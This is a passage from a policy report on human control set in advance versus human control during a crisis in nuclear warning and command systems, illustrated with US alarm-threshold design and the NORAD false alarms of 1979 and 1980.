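# Human control set in advance and human control during the crisis in nuclear warning and command automation

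## Two kinds of human control, and how a nuclear warning becomes a decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers, links and procedures that warn a state of attack and carry launch orders to its nuclear forces. People control this system at two different times. Long before any crisis, engineers and commanders choose how strong a signal must be to trigger an alarm, write the software, draw up attack plans, settle who may order what, and train the crews. If an alarm comes, officers on duty and finally a head of state must judge whether it is real and how to respond. Nuclear forces face the practical problem of how far the earlier control can replace the later, as do air and missile defence forces, whose crews may have even less time to judge.

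American planners expect NC3 to meet two demands, "always" and "never". *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that the forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, whatever the conditions, and that no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. The demands conflict, since a lock that makes an unauthorised launch harder also adds a way for an authorised launch to fail. The system has more than 250 components, and nobody designed it as a whole. The armed services added radars, satellites, command posts and radio links one programme at a time from the 1950s onwards.

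### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems differ from state to state and much about them is secret, so this section uses the American chain, which officials have described in some detail, as its example. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs that chain from official documents and interviews with former officials, including General Robert Kehler, who once headed US Strategic Command. Knight-Boyle borrows the political scientist Peter Feaver's distinction between cases where the president wakes up the military to ask for a strike and cases where the military wakes up the president to report an incoming one. Planners built the system for the second case, in which time is short.

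A nuclear warning begins when infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine's plume soon after launch. Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report the launch to their commanders and give an initial statement of how confident they are that an attack is under way. In judging this, they consider other intelligence and the state of the world as well as the sensor data, so the same signal is more likely to reach the president if the United States is already in a crisis with the country it came from.

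A telephone conference follows. Advisers join first to work out what is happening, then more senior people, then the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and finally, if they think it necessary, the president. If the screens showed a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the duty officer in charge at the Pentagon centre would probably skip the intermediate steps and bring in the president at once.

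Meanwhile, five radar sites in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can track missiles in mid-flight at ranges of about 3,000 miles. Radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, so a fault or natural effect that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. Specialists call confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology".

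If the president wants to discuss a nuclear response, the talk becomes a formal decision conference, run by the duty officer at the Pentagon. A military aide who is always with the president carries a briefcase with a "black book" of prepared strike options. The president may choose one of them, do nothing, or ask Strategic Command to build a new option on the spot. Planners can do that fairly quickly for a few weapons, but not for a strike of hundreds, partly because lawyers still have to review it. The president then reads out a code that proves his identity, and the Pentagon centre turns his choice into an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters. Crews in missile silos and submarines check the message against codes in their own safes, unlock the weapons and launch them. No one can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

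The times below come from Knight-Boyle and from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Flight of a long-range missile from Russia to the United States | 30 minutes |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine near the US coast | 15 minutes |
| Radars pick up a long-range missile | 10 minutes after its launch |
| President hears the warning, weighs it and decides | under 10 minutes |
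| Pentagon centre sends the order | 1 minute |
| Silo-based missiles leave | as little as 2 minutes after the order |
| Submarine missiles are ready to leave | 15 minutes after the order |

Even if the missiles came from Russia, the president might therefore be on the call before the radars had confirmed anything. Knight-Boyle notes that the president could order a launch on the satellite evidence alone.

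The ten-minute limit applies only if the president wants to fire before incoming warheads destroy the silos or cripple the command system, an option analysts call launch on warning. US officials tend to prefer the term "launch under attack", meaning a launch after several independent sensors have reported an attack. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, consider that term misleading, since the American missiles would still leave before any attacking warhead went off. The president does not have to take this option. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, bombers can leave their bases early, and current policy allows a president to "ride out" an attack and answer it afterwards, as Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*. She also describes a proposal in which the president would decide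 during the attack to retaliate but order the forces to wait until a set hour, though she doubts that the military would adopt it.

Defenders of the prompt option answer that having it alongside delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack. Critics reply that missiles in fixed silos create pressure to launch them before they are destroyed, whatever the policy allows. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) supports both points: a president can always wait and gather information, but in some circumstances waiting could leave the country worse off. It seems clear that the deadline is partly a product of earlier choices. Physics determines flight times, but planners chose to keep missiles in known locations, on high alert, with a launch procedure that takes two minutes.

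### Control by design and control in the moment

*Control by design* is the control people exercise before a system is used, through thresholds, software, rules, delegated authority and training. *Control in the moment* is the control people exercise during the event, when they can see the situation and change the outcome. Both operate throughout the warning chain, and control by design sometimes deliberately limits control in the moment. For example, five crews of two officers watch over each squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough. All six officers in three of the crews could refuse a valid order and the missiles would still launch. The two-vote rule, set in advance, therefore limits how much a refusal during the event can affect the outcome.

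The distinction comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, and since 2017 in a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Much of the discussion was about phrases such as "in the loop", "on the loop" and "appropriate levels of human judgement". The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) tried to offer something more exact. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*, the panel formed in March 2017 with funding from the German Federal Foreign Office, and its members included robotics engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former soldiers.

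By March 2019 the panel's two terms were under discussion at the conference, where the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and scholars, welcomed iPRAW's suggestion "to distinguish control-by-design and control-in-use". (Control in use is the same as control in the moment.) In August, iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019) linked human control to the requirements of the laws of war. A working paper from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2015), had already included a weapon's design and testing, and the training of its operators, in meaningful human control. In 2019 the governments also agreed on a guiding principle that human–machine interaction may be "implemented at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon".

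*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes control through design and judgement on the spot as different but complementary. In its 2019 statement to the talks, iPRAW defined human control as situational understanding plus options for intervention, and it wanted both in the design of a system as well as in its use. On that view, designers exercise control partly by making it possible for someone else to exercise it later. They can provide an interface that lets the operator understand why the system produced a given result, and failure modes that stop the use of force at once and give people enough time and information to take over. In a working paper for the same talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2019) listed what a human supervisor needs: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so. A president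 in a warning conference has the mechanism until the missiles leave, but it is much more doubtful that he or she has the awareness and the time.

### Two weapons with the same function

iPRAW illustrated its approach with a pair of imaginary weapons. Both select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions and does nothing else. The other intercepts them too, and then fires back at the place they came from. For the interceptor, the panel thought, people could achieve meaningful control through the design of the system and continued supervision once it is running. For the counterattacking weapon they could not. Someone would first have to understand the situation at the source of the enemy fire and make a legal judgement about it.

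The technical function is the same in both cases, so the panel argued that definitions of "automation" and "autonomy" miss what matters. The cases differ in what a designer can know beforehand. A shell on its way to a base is much the same object wherever it appears, and destroying it in the air usually harms nobody. The place it was fired from might be an empty field or the yard of a hospital, and no one writing the software can tell which. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) explains that the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so its user does not know the specific target, or the time and place at which force will land. It recommends limits on the weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, limits on the environment (keeping civilians out of it, for instance), and supervision by people who can step in. Commanders can settle most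 of the first two beforehand, but supervision has to happen while the weapon is operating.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for ICRAC, reached roughly the same conclusion. They found it deeply problematic to rely only on control before activation when civilians are present, but allowed that milder forms of control might be enough for certain defensive systems. Even the easy case depends on sensors that can tell a munition from an aircraft. Air defence disasters over the Persian Gulf in 1988 and in Iraq in 2003 happened because a crew and its system mistook a plane for a threat.

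The example applies quite well to nuclear forces. A missile-defence interceptor resembles the first weapon. A retaliatory strike on warning resembles the second, on the largest possible scale, because it fires at the source of an attack on the evidence of sensors that detect only the incoming fire. Governments have been slow to work out the consequences. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that humans must keep control of nuclear decisions, but no clear statement from any state of which specific actions that covers.

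### Is a decision written into software still a human decision?

The most ambitious case for control by design appeared in 2018 on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, under the heading "Autonomous control is human control". According to the blog's disclaimer, its posts do not state the ICRC's position. The argument has the following steps.

1. The control system of an autonomous weapon is a computer running software that people wrote.
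2. Barring malfunctions, that software determines everything the weapon does, including when it attacks and how it responds to changes around it. This holds even if the weapon learns, because people wrote the procedure by which it learns.
3. A computer, being an inanimate object, does not make decisions in the sense in which people do. It executes a process that people defined.
4. So whoever chooses between an autonomous weapon and a manual one is choosing between a human decision made live and a human decision process that someone specified earlier.
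5. Autonomous control is therefore an exercise of human control, whether or not anyone can oversee the weapon or intervene in real time.

In the writer's view, the law binds attackers exactly as before, and they may rely on autonomous functions only as far as they can show that the result will respect the law and the commander's intent. Some operations will therefore need a good deal of direct human involvement. The writer also concedes that the nature of the decision changes, since an operator may make broad, "policy-like" choices and leave individual targets to the software.

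Step 1 is plainly true, and step 3 is hard to dispute. Step 2 is weaker because it holds only "barring malfunctions", and a false alarm is very often a malfunction or an input that the programmers never imagined. One reader of the post asked what was meaningful about control that works only in a limited range of situations and only if all goes as planned. The writer answered that one should judge the combined effect of every form of control, including live inputs, which is sensible but partly retreats from step 5. Another reader could not see how programmers control a machine that goes on learning after they have finished. The reply was that developers would have to limit beforehand what the machine could learn, and that it was still an open question whether each new behaviour would need its own legal review. Step 5 also does not follow from step 4, because people who write a rule are a cause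 of whatever happens under it but do not necessarily control what happens in a situation they never considered.

ICRAC's statement of March 2019, delivered by Peter Asaro, contains the natural reply to the blog post, though it was not a direct answer. Asaro accepted the distinction between design and use and added that final responsibility for force lies in the particular situation in which people use it. He said that weapons law governs design and should rule out any weapon that can operate without meaningful human control, while the rules on targeting govern use. At the time of the attack, the person attacking should be fully aware of the target area, able to react to anything unforeseen since the planning, actively involved with enough time to deliberate, and able to call the attack off quickly.

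Both sides agree that people wrote the software, but they disagree about whether control requires someone to have the particular situation in view. ICRAC seems to have the stronger case, since the hardest events are the ones nobody foresaw when the rules were written. But its conditions for control during a crisis are demanding. The American nuclear chain does not meet them even though a human makes the final decision, because the president sees the target area only through other people's reports, has minutes to deliberate, and cannot call back a missile.

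### Four questions for each case

Arguments of this kind are hard to settle in the abstract, so this report applies the same four questions to ten cases from nuclear forces, naval air defence and missile defence.

- *What did people fix in advance?* The answer may be a number in a computer program, a rule of engagement, a standing permission to fire or a habit that training instilled.
- *Who could change it in the crisis?* Sometimes an officer can override a setting with a word. Sometimes only an engineer hundreds of miles away could, or nobody.
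- *What happened when events fell outside the plan?* Planners know that such novel situations will come. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he used to run exercises at Strategic Command on scenarios that appeared nowhere in the planning guidance, because people grow comfortable preparing for what they expect.
- *Who answered for the result?* The governments in Geneva agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. That leaves open which human being carries it: the one who pressed the button, the commander who approved the rule, or the engineer who wrote it into the system years before.

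## Alarm thresholds in US missile warning

The first of the ten cases is the alarm threshold, the strength of evidence at which a warning system reports an event as a possible attack. Commanders and engineers set it long before any alarm. With a lower threshold, the system is less likely to miss a real attack that begins with faint or unusual launches, but it mistakes more fires and reflections for missiles.

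US Strategic Command's rules for crews handling missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions are in Strategic Instruction 534-16, a 111-page document. It issued the instruction in September 2011 and released a censored copy in November 2018, after a freedom-of-information request by the Nautilus Institute, a research group. Peter Hayes, the institute's director, quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (2026). He acknowledges that Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction and modernised much of the equipment since 2011, but he thinks the basic design still holds.

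### Detection, discrimination and notification

Strategic Command divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means analysing the event's direction, location and other features to judge whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centres, by voice or from computer to computer.

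Errors can enter at any of the three stages. If noise looks enough like a launch, the sensor system or its operator may report a missile that does not exist. A real rocket can also cause errors at the discrimination stage, so the rules define a threat beforehand as any missile event that could endanger North America and the area within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces, interests or allies. Staff sort planned American and Canadian launches in advance by how likely the sensors are to detect them and whether they could become reportable events.

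The instruction ties each role to an "anomalous report rate", which is roughly how often the system reports something that is not what it seems. Strategic Command describes the relationship between the two as adjustable, so planners can choose how many false reports to accept, but it adds that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

Barbara Marsh's thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), written when she was a US Navy lieutenant, describes the same trade-off in statistical terms. The two possible errors are doing nothing during an attack and retaliating when there is no attack. Marsh held that no one can make either error rarer without making the other more common, and that the most a policy can do is find the best balance. This is true for a given set of sensors. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but someone must then decide how much to reduce each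 one.

### Assured warning and unambiguous warning

Strategic Command balances speed against accuracy differently depending on who will receive the warning. Theatre warning serves American and allied forces abroad, who may face missiles with short flight times. Theatre commanders have adopted what they call "assured" warning, in which crews report as fast as they can and accept more false reports. Each message estimates the time of impact and the area at risk, and crews refine it as more data arrive. Strategic warning serves the president, the Secretary of Defense, the Canadian government and other senior users. For these users, the instruction requires timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous information, and leaves little room for error.

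The difference makes sense given how people use each warning. Theatre warning mainly supports passive defence, such as taking shelter, so a false report usually means soldiers spend some time in a bunker, while a missed missile may kill them. A false strategic warning could reach a president who has the option of launching before the warheads arrive. Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show frequent criticism of that option since the late 1970s because of the risk of an accidental launch, but successive administrations kept it.

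Both policies can use the same satellites. One control station in Colorado processes the infrared data and sends theatre information over one network and strategic information over another, so the policies differ largely in their rules for releasing a report. An operator who mistakes a theatre missile for a strategic one, or the reverse, therefore also applies the wrong policy. Strategic Command lists this "event mistyping" among the reporting errors it expects. Hayes worries about the shared equipment. He recalls that experts in the 1980s took some comfort from the loose links between regional commands, which might have contained a local error, and he fears that a centralised system could now amplify one within minutes. He bases this fear on the layout of the networks, not on an actual incident.

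Hayes thinks it "likely often misleading if not delusional" to build procedures on the expectation of unambiguous information, because information in the real world is usually degraded. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that dividing intelligence warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous gives policymakers a false sense of security. Her argument applies only partly to missile warning, because intelligence that a war is coming is less precise than a satellite's reading of a rocket plume. But Strategic Command's admission about anomalous reports supports the same criticism. It is probably fairest to read "unambiguous" as an instruction to demand strong evidence and confirmation, not as a description of what the president will receive.

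### Two-action release

In peacetime, an operator in a theatre warning unit must take two separate actions to send out a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. This "two-action release" is meant to prevent inadvertent releases. Hayes points out that it differs from the better-known two-person rule because one operator performs both actions. In a crisis or a war, site commanders may switch to single-action release at their own discretion. The arrangement is older than the instruction and appears in almost the same words in U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), a directive on theatre warning.

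The rule combines control by design with control in the moment. Planners fixed the safeguard beforehand, along with who may relax it and when. A second press will catch a slip of the hand, but an operator who sincerely mistakes a reflection for a missile will press twice. Dropping the second press therefore probably saves a few seconds and reduces accuracy only slightly. The more important concern is that the design allows a check to be removed just as the consequences of a mistaken report grow.

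During an event, crews must cancel a false report at once, by data message and by voice. If a system fault is producing false reports, they can shut down their own dissemination equipment until someone corrects the fault. Strategic Command's terms suggest that it considers a missed missile a worse error than a false alarm. It calls a report of a missile that did not exist a "false report", and the failure to report a real missile that meets the criteria a "mission failure".

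The instruction also specifies who must assess sensor reports. The commander of NORAD assesses attacks on North America, regional commanders report on attacks on forces and allies in their areas, and the head of Strategic Command takes over the assessment if a regional command cannot provide it. A separate office is responsible for keeping the system to its standards, partly through boards that review changes to procedures and equipment. It is harder to identify one person responsible for the number of false reports those standards permit.

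### Setting the number

Robert Turner's *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures* (1969), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, uses hypothetical figures to show how a designer might choose a threshold. The system in his example counts the missile launches it has detected in the past five minutes and sends a warning when the count reaches a set number. Turner defined an attack as at least 20 missiles within five minutes and required the system to detect such an attack with a probability of 0.95. If the sensors detect each launch with a probability of 0.7, a threshold of 11 meets that requirement.

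He then asked how often noise alone would produce 11 detections in five minutes. He assumed that two false warnings a year would be acceptable, because a warning of this type would only put forces on alert. The system stays within that limit if the sensors make about 20 false detections an hour, scattered at random. But the rate of false warnings is extremely sensitive to this background. With 10 false detections an hour, there would be about one false warning in 600 years, and with 50 an hour there would be about 3,000 a year. Setting the threshold at 11 therefore also assumes that the background will stay as it was during the tests.

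Raising the threshold reduces false warnings but lets an enemy fire more missiles without setting off the alarm. If better sensors detected 99 per cent of launches, a designer could raise the threshold to 19 and suppress almost all false warnings, but an enemy could then fire 18 missiles without triggering a warning, compared with 10 before. Turner advised using the lowest threshold that keeps false warnings tolerable.

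The acceptable error rate for a warning depends on how people respond to it. Turner imagined low-level warnings that put forces on alert, intermediate ones that send bombers into the air, and top-level ones that trigger a launch, each with its own rate. He wrote that planners would set these rates "somewhat subjectively", according to the consequences of a false response.

Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with picking signals out of noise, makes the subjective part explicit. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, a system should report an attack when

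evidence ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here *p* is the prior probability, the chance of an attack before any sensor has reported anything. The evidence ratio is how many times likelier the sensor reading is during an attack than without one. Each cost is the extra harm an error does compared with the right decision. If *p* is one in a million and the two errors are equally bad, the evidence ratio must be about a million. If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, a ratio of about 10,000 is enough. If a false alarm is 100 times worse than a miss, the ratio must be about 100 million.

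Engineers can work out the left-hand side of the formula from tests and physics, but the right-hand side depends on a guess about an adversary's intentions and a judgement about which disaster is worse. Two engineers with identical data could therefore choose very different thresholds without either making a mathematical error. Every threshold implies such a guess and such a judgement, even if no one wrote them down. How much harm a miss would do also depends on a country's forces, and it is greater for a country that keeps its missiles in silos than for one that relies on submarines. In missile warning, people make all these judgements in peacetime, usually years before the alarm they apply to.

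### What one alarm is worth

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose the chance that an attack begins in any given hour is one in a million. A sensor has a 99% chance of reporting a real attack and a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm in an hour without one. On average, there would be one false alarm about every 14 months and one attack about every 114 years. The table shows the expected counts over a billion hours.

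| Situation | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period, one sensor | 990 | 100,000 | about 1% |
| Calm period, two sensors agree, errors independent | 980 | 10 | about 99% |
| Calm period, two sensors agree, one false alarm in ten fools both | 980 | 10,000 | about 9% |
| Crisis with a prior of 1 in 1,000, one sensor | 990,000 | 99,900 | about 91% |

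In this example, 99 out of 100 alarms from a highly accurate sensor are false in a calm period, because attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. A single alarm has an evidence ratio of 9,900. If the two errors are equally bad, the formula requires a ratio of a million in the calm period but only about 1,000 in the crisis, so one alarm falls well short of the threshold in the first case and easily exceeds it in the second.

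### Two sensors and the errors they share

Adding a second sensor improves the reliability of warnings more than any plausible upgrade to the first, which is the argument for dual phenomenology. In the NORAD procedure Marsh described, the commander reported "high confidence" in a threat if more than one family of sensors had confirmed it.

Almost all of the benefit of requiring warning systems to agree comes from the independence of their errors. Turner considered three systems that each give two false warnings a year and feed a single centre. If a warning from any one of them is enough, the centre passes on six false warnings a year. If two must agree, the rate falls to about one in 31 years, and if all three must agree, to one in 24,000 years. With a stricter setting for the confirming systems, the last figure becomes one in 800 million years. No existing machine can be trusted to that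 degree, and the figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Turner noted that false detections by different systems may not be independent.

His paper also gives an example of how shared errors affect a single system. If each natural event tripped two sensors at once and the computer failed to recognise the two signals as one event, the same 20 or so false detections an hour would produce 149 false warnings a year instead of two. If the false detections came in threes, they would produce more than 1,000.

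Infrared and radar sensors rarely share a physical weakness, but other things can fool both. A rocket carrying a satellite is hot and reflects radar, so both sensors can detect it correctly and the warning can still be false if the rocket's purpose is misjudged. Data from both sensors may also pass through the same computers, communication lines and displays, and the false alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 began in such equipment, not in the sensors. If even one false alarm in ten fools both sensors, as in the table's third row, agreement between them means an attack about 9 per cent of the time, not 99 per cent.

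Software can also create shared errors. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that China probably wants to use technology to reduce the risk of false alarms, since political or regulatory safeguards could slow its response. It adds that Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensor types, along with optimism that artificial intelligence can tell real alarms from false ones, undermines dual phenomenology. If one program combines the data before anyone sees it, officers receive one assessment where they might have had two, and a flaw in that program affects everything they see.

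Requiring confirmation can also make a warning system more likely to miss a real attack, and it takes time. In Turner's example, each system detects an attack with a probability of 0.95. Requiring two of three systems to agree raises the group's probability of detection to 0.99, but requiring all three lowers it to 0.86 unless the confirming systems use a lower threshold. Marsh estimated that the second kind of sensor would report between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. For a missile launched from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore, with a flight time of 12 minutes, she found that this left the president three minutes to decide at best, and none at worst. If the president wants to fire before impact, the check that does most to make an alarm believable may therefore come too late in the attack that allows the least time.

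### The same alarm in peace and in crisis

These numbers are an argument for control by design. Designers can estimate the detection and false-alarm rates from tests, and, as Turner noted, other countries' missile trials provide some of the evidence. They can debate the consequences of errors without a deadline, require a second sensor, and write a rule that treats alarms the same at any hour. An officer with a few minutes to respond to a frightening screen is badly placed to do any of this, and will probably not work out unaided that 99 out of 100 alarms from a 99 per cent accurate sensor can be false.

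But a designer cannot know the prior probability of attack on the day of the alarm. The first and last rows of the table show alarms from the same sensor at the same setting, yet the chance of attack is 1 per cent in one case and 91 per cent in the other. People on duty can supply the missing context from intelligence and the news, and the American warning chain expects them to. The need for context is also a reason to keep several organisations involved. According to *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense*, an article from National Defense University Press, homeland defence requires four commands to combine strategic and tactical indications, and cutting apparent duplication to save money would create an unacceptable risk.

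People have no reliable way to estimate the prior either. If the true figure in the crisis were one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, a single alarm would mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack. Nobody can distinguish between those two probabilities by reading diplomatic cables. Marsh also warned of the opposite mistake, in which operators and presidents hesitate over a real attack because a surprise attack in peacetime is practically unimaginable.

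A crisis also changes the false-alarm rate. According to Hayes, crews at the satellite control station detect between six and 20 missiles on an uneventful shift, but combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day. Crews then have more real launches to misjudge, and units may have switched to single-action release. If these conditions made false alarms ten times as common in the illustration, the chance of attack after a crisis alarm would be about 50 per cent, not 91 per cent. An officer who finds the alarm more credible because of the tension is right that the prior probability of attack is higher, but may still be far too confident.

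Designers could try to account for context, for example by setting a different threshold for each level of alert. Someone would still have to decide which level applied, and a wrong choice would shift every threshold at once. Turner mentioned systems that would change their settings in response to strategic intelligence, and he thought his own analysis had neglected the need to adapt. He left humans out of his calculations, remarking that designers could add them later to supervise, adjust the criteria and deal with unforeseen situations. He conceded that this might conflict with the generally accepted philosophy.

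## The false alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, NORAD's computers sent other command posts reports of a Soviet missile attack that no sensor had detected. The errors came from test data and a communications device, downstream of the sensors, so no alarm threshold could have filtered them out.

At that time, four command posts received missile warnings: NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; its alternate in Maryland; and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If data looked threatening or ambiguous, the duty officers held a telephone conference at one of three levels. A missile display conference linked the duty officers. A threat assessment conference added senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of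 Staff, and started the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), lists 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, or about twelve a day in the later period. Officers held another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to deal with possible threats to North America. They convened only four threat assessment conferences over the whole eighteen months. Two were for the alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. The third came in October 1979, when a radar mistook a decaying rocket body for a submarine-launched missile, and the fourth in March 1980, when a Soviet training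 launch seemed for a time to be heading for the United States. NORAD estimated that its computers and communications equipment produced a false message two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records.

### 9 November 1979

NORAD was using a simulated Soviet attack to test new software on the computer system that also produced live warnings, and some of the simulated data reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, since investigators never found out how the data reached the displays. Lieutenant General James Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

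The fullest official account of the 1979 alarm is a memo from the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, to President Carter. William Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded it within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed a mass raid that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A later National Security Archive collection gives the total on the screens as 1,400. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Several command posts saw it at once, so it did not look like a local fault.

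Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD. NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally, but the satellites had reported no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Meanwhile the Pentagon's duty officer had called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times, with the test data flowing for three minutes and NORAD taking eight to say it was confident that no attack was under way. The eight-minute figure may be for the formal statement and the six-minute figure for the officers' shared conclusion.

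NORAD launched ten fighters in those minutes. The president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747 from which he could direct a nuclear war, took off without him. In its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) to NATO, the State Department said the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and had turned back within a few minutes.

Accounts of how the nuclear forces responded conflict. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear unit. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown was writing to the president in a secret memo within two weeks of the alarm, but he was also defending his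 own department. A preliminary warning to missile crews, without a formal change of alert, could explain part of the conflict, but not the report that bomber crews boarded their planes.

The date of the best-known story about these alarms is also doubtful. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no missiles. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. The hour and the changing missile count fit 3 June 1980 better, and Odom was listening to the conference call that night, which he described as "eerie". Gates may have merged the two events.

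### 3 and 6 June 1980

The June fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Maryland post's display showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody reacted, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

The official records of 3 June use different clocks and disagree on some details. Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the sequence below from the Senate report, Brown's memos and *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a chronology by Captain Victor Budura, a NORAD officer. All times are Washington time.

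| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller orders crews to their bombers and tankers to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| about 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
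| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference; a display soon shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
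| 02:57 | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

At Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, the crew of the president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off. The senior watch officer then told them to hold, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown. No SAC aircraft taxied or took off.

The duty officers could check the alarm because the satellites and the coastal radars that watch for submarine missiles fed all four posts directly. An officer at SAC could therefore see both NORAD's analysis and the raw sensor reports, and the raw reports stayed blank throughout. Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that every post concluded within minutes that the data were false. Besides the blank sensor reports, the officers cited the lack of any pattern that a real attack would produce and the very different numbers shown at different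 posts. The senators also report that SAC called NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD said it had no sign of a launch.

It is unclear why the alarm then lasted another half-hour. The Pentagon officer upgraded the conference nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. Hart and Goldwater say the upgrade was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers that explanation far too generous, since the upgrade itself triggered the take-off of the Pacific aircraft, which stayed in the air for several hours.

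NORAD then put its computers back into their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error, and installed a "software trap" to catch it. The error came back on the afternoon of 6 June, but the trap did not immediately identify it. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and Maryland's showed 2,020. Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon convened a display conference. About a minute and a half after that, NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the data, and the conference ended four minutes after the first display. SAC continued its alert for another 13 minutes. A White House memo of the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference and that the president's aircraft did not move.

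### The faults built in beforehand, and their repair

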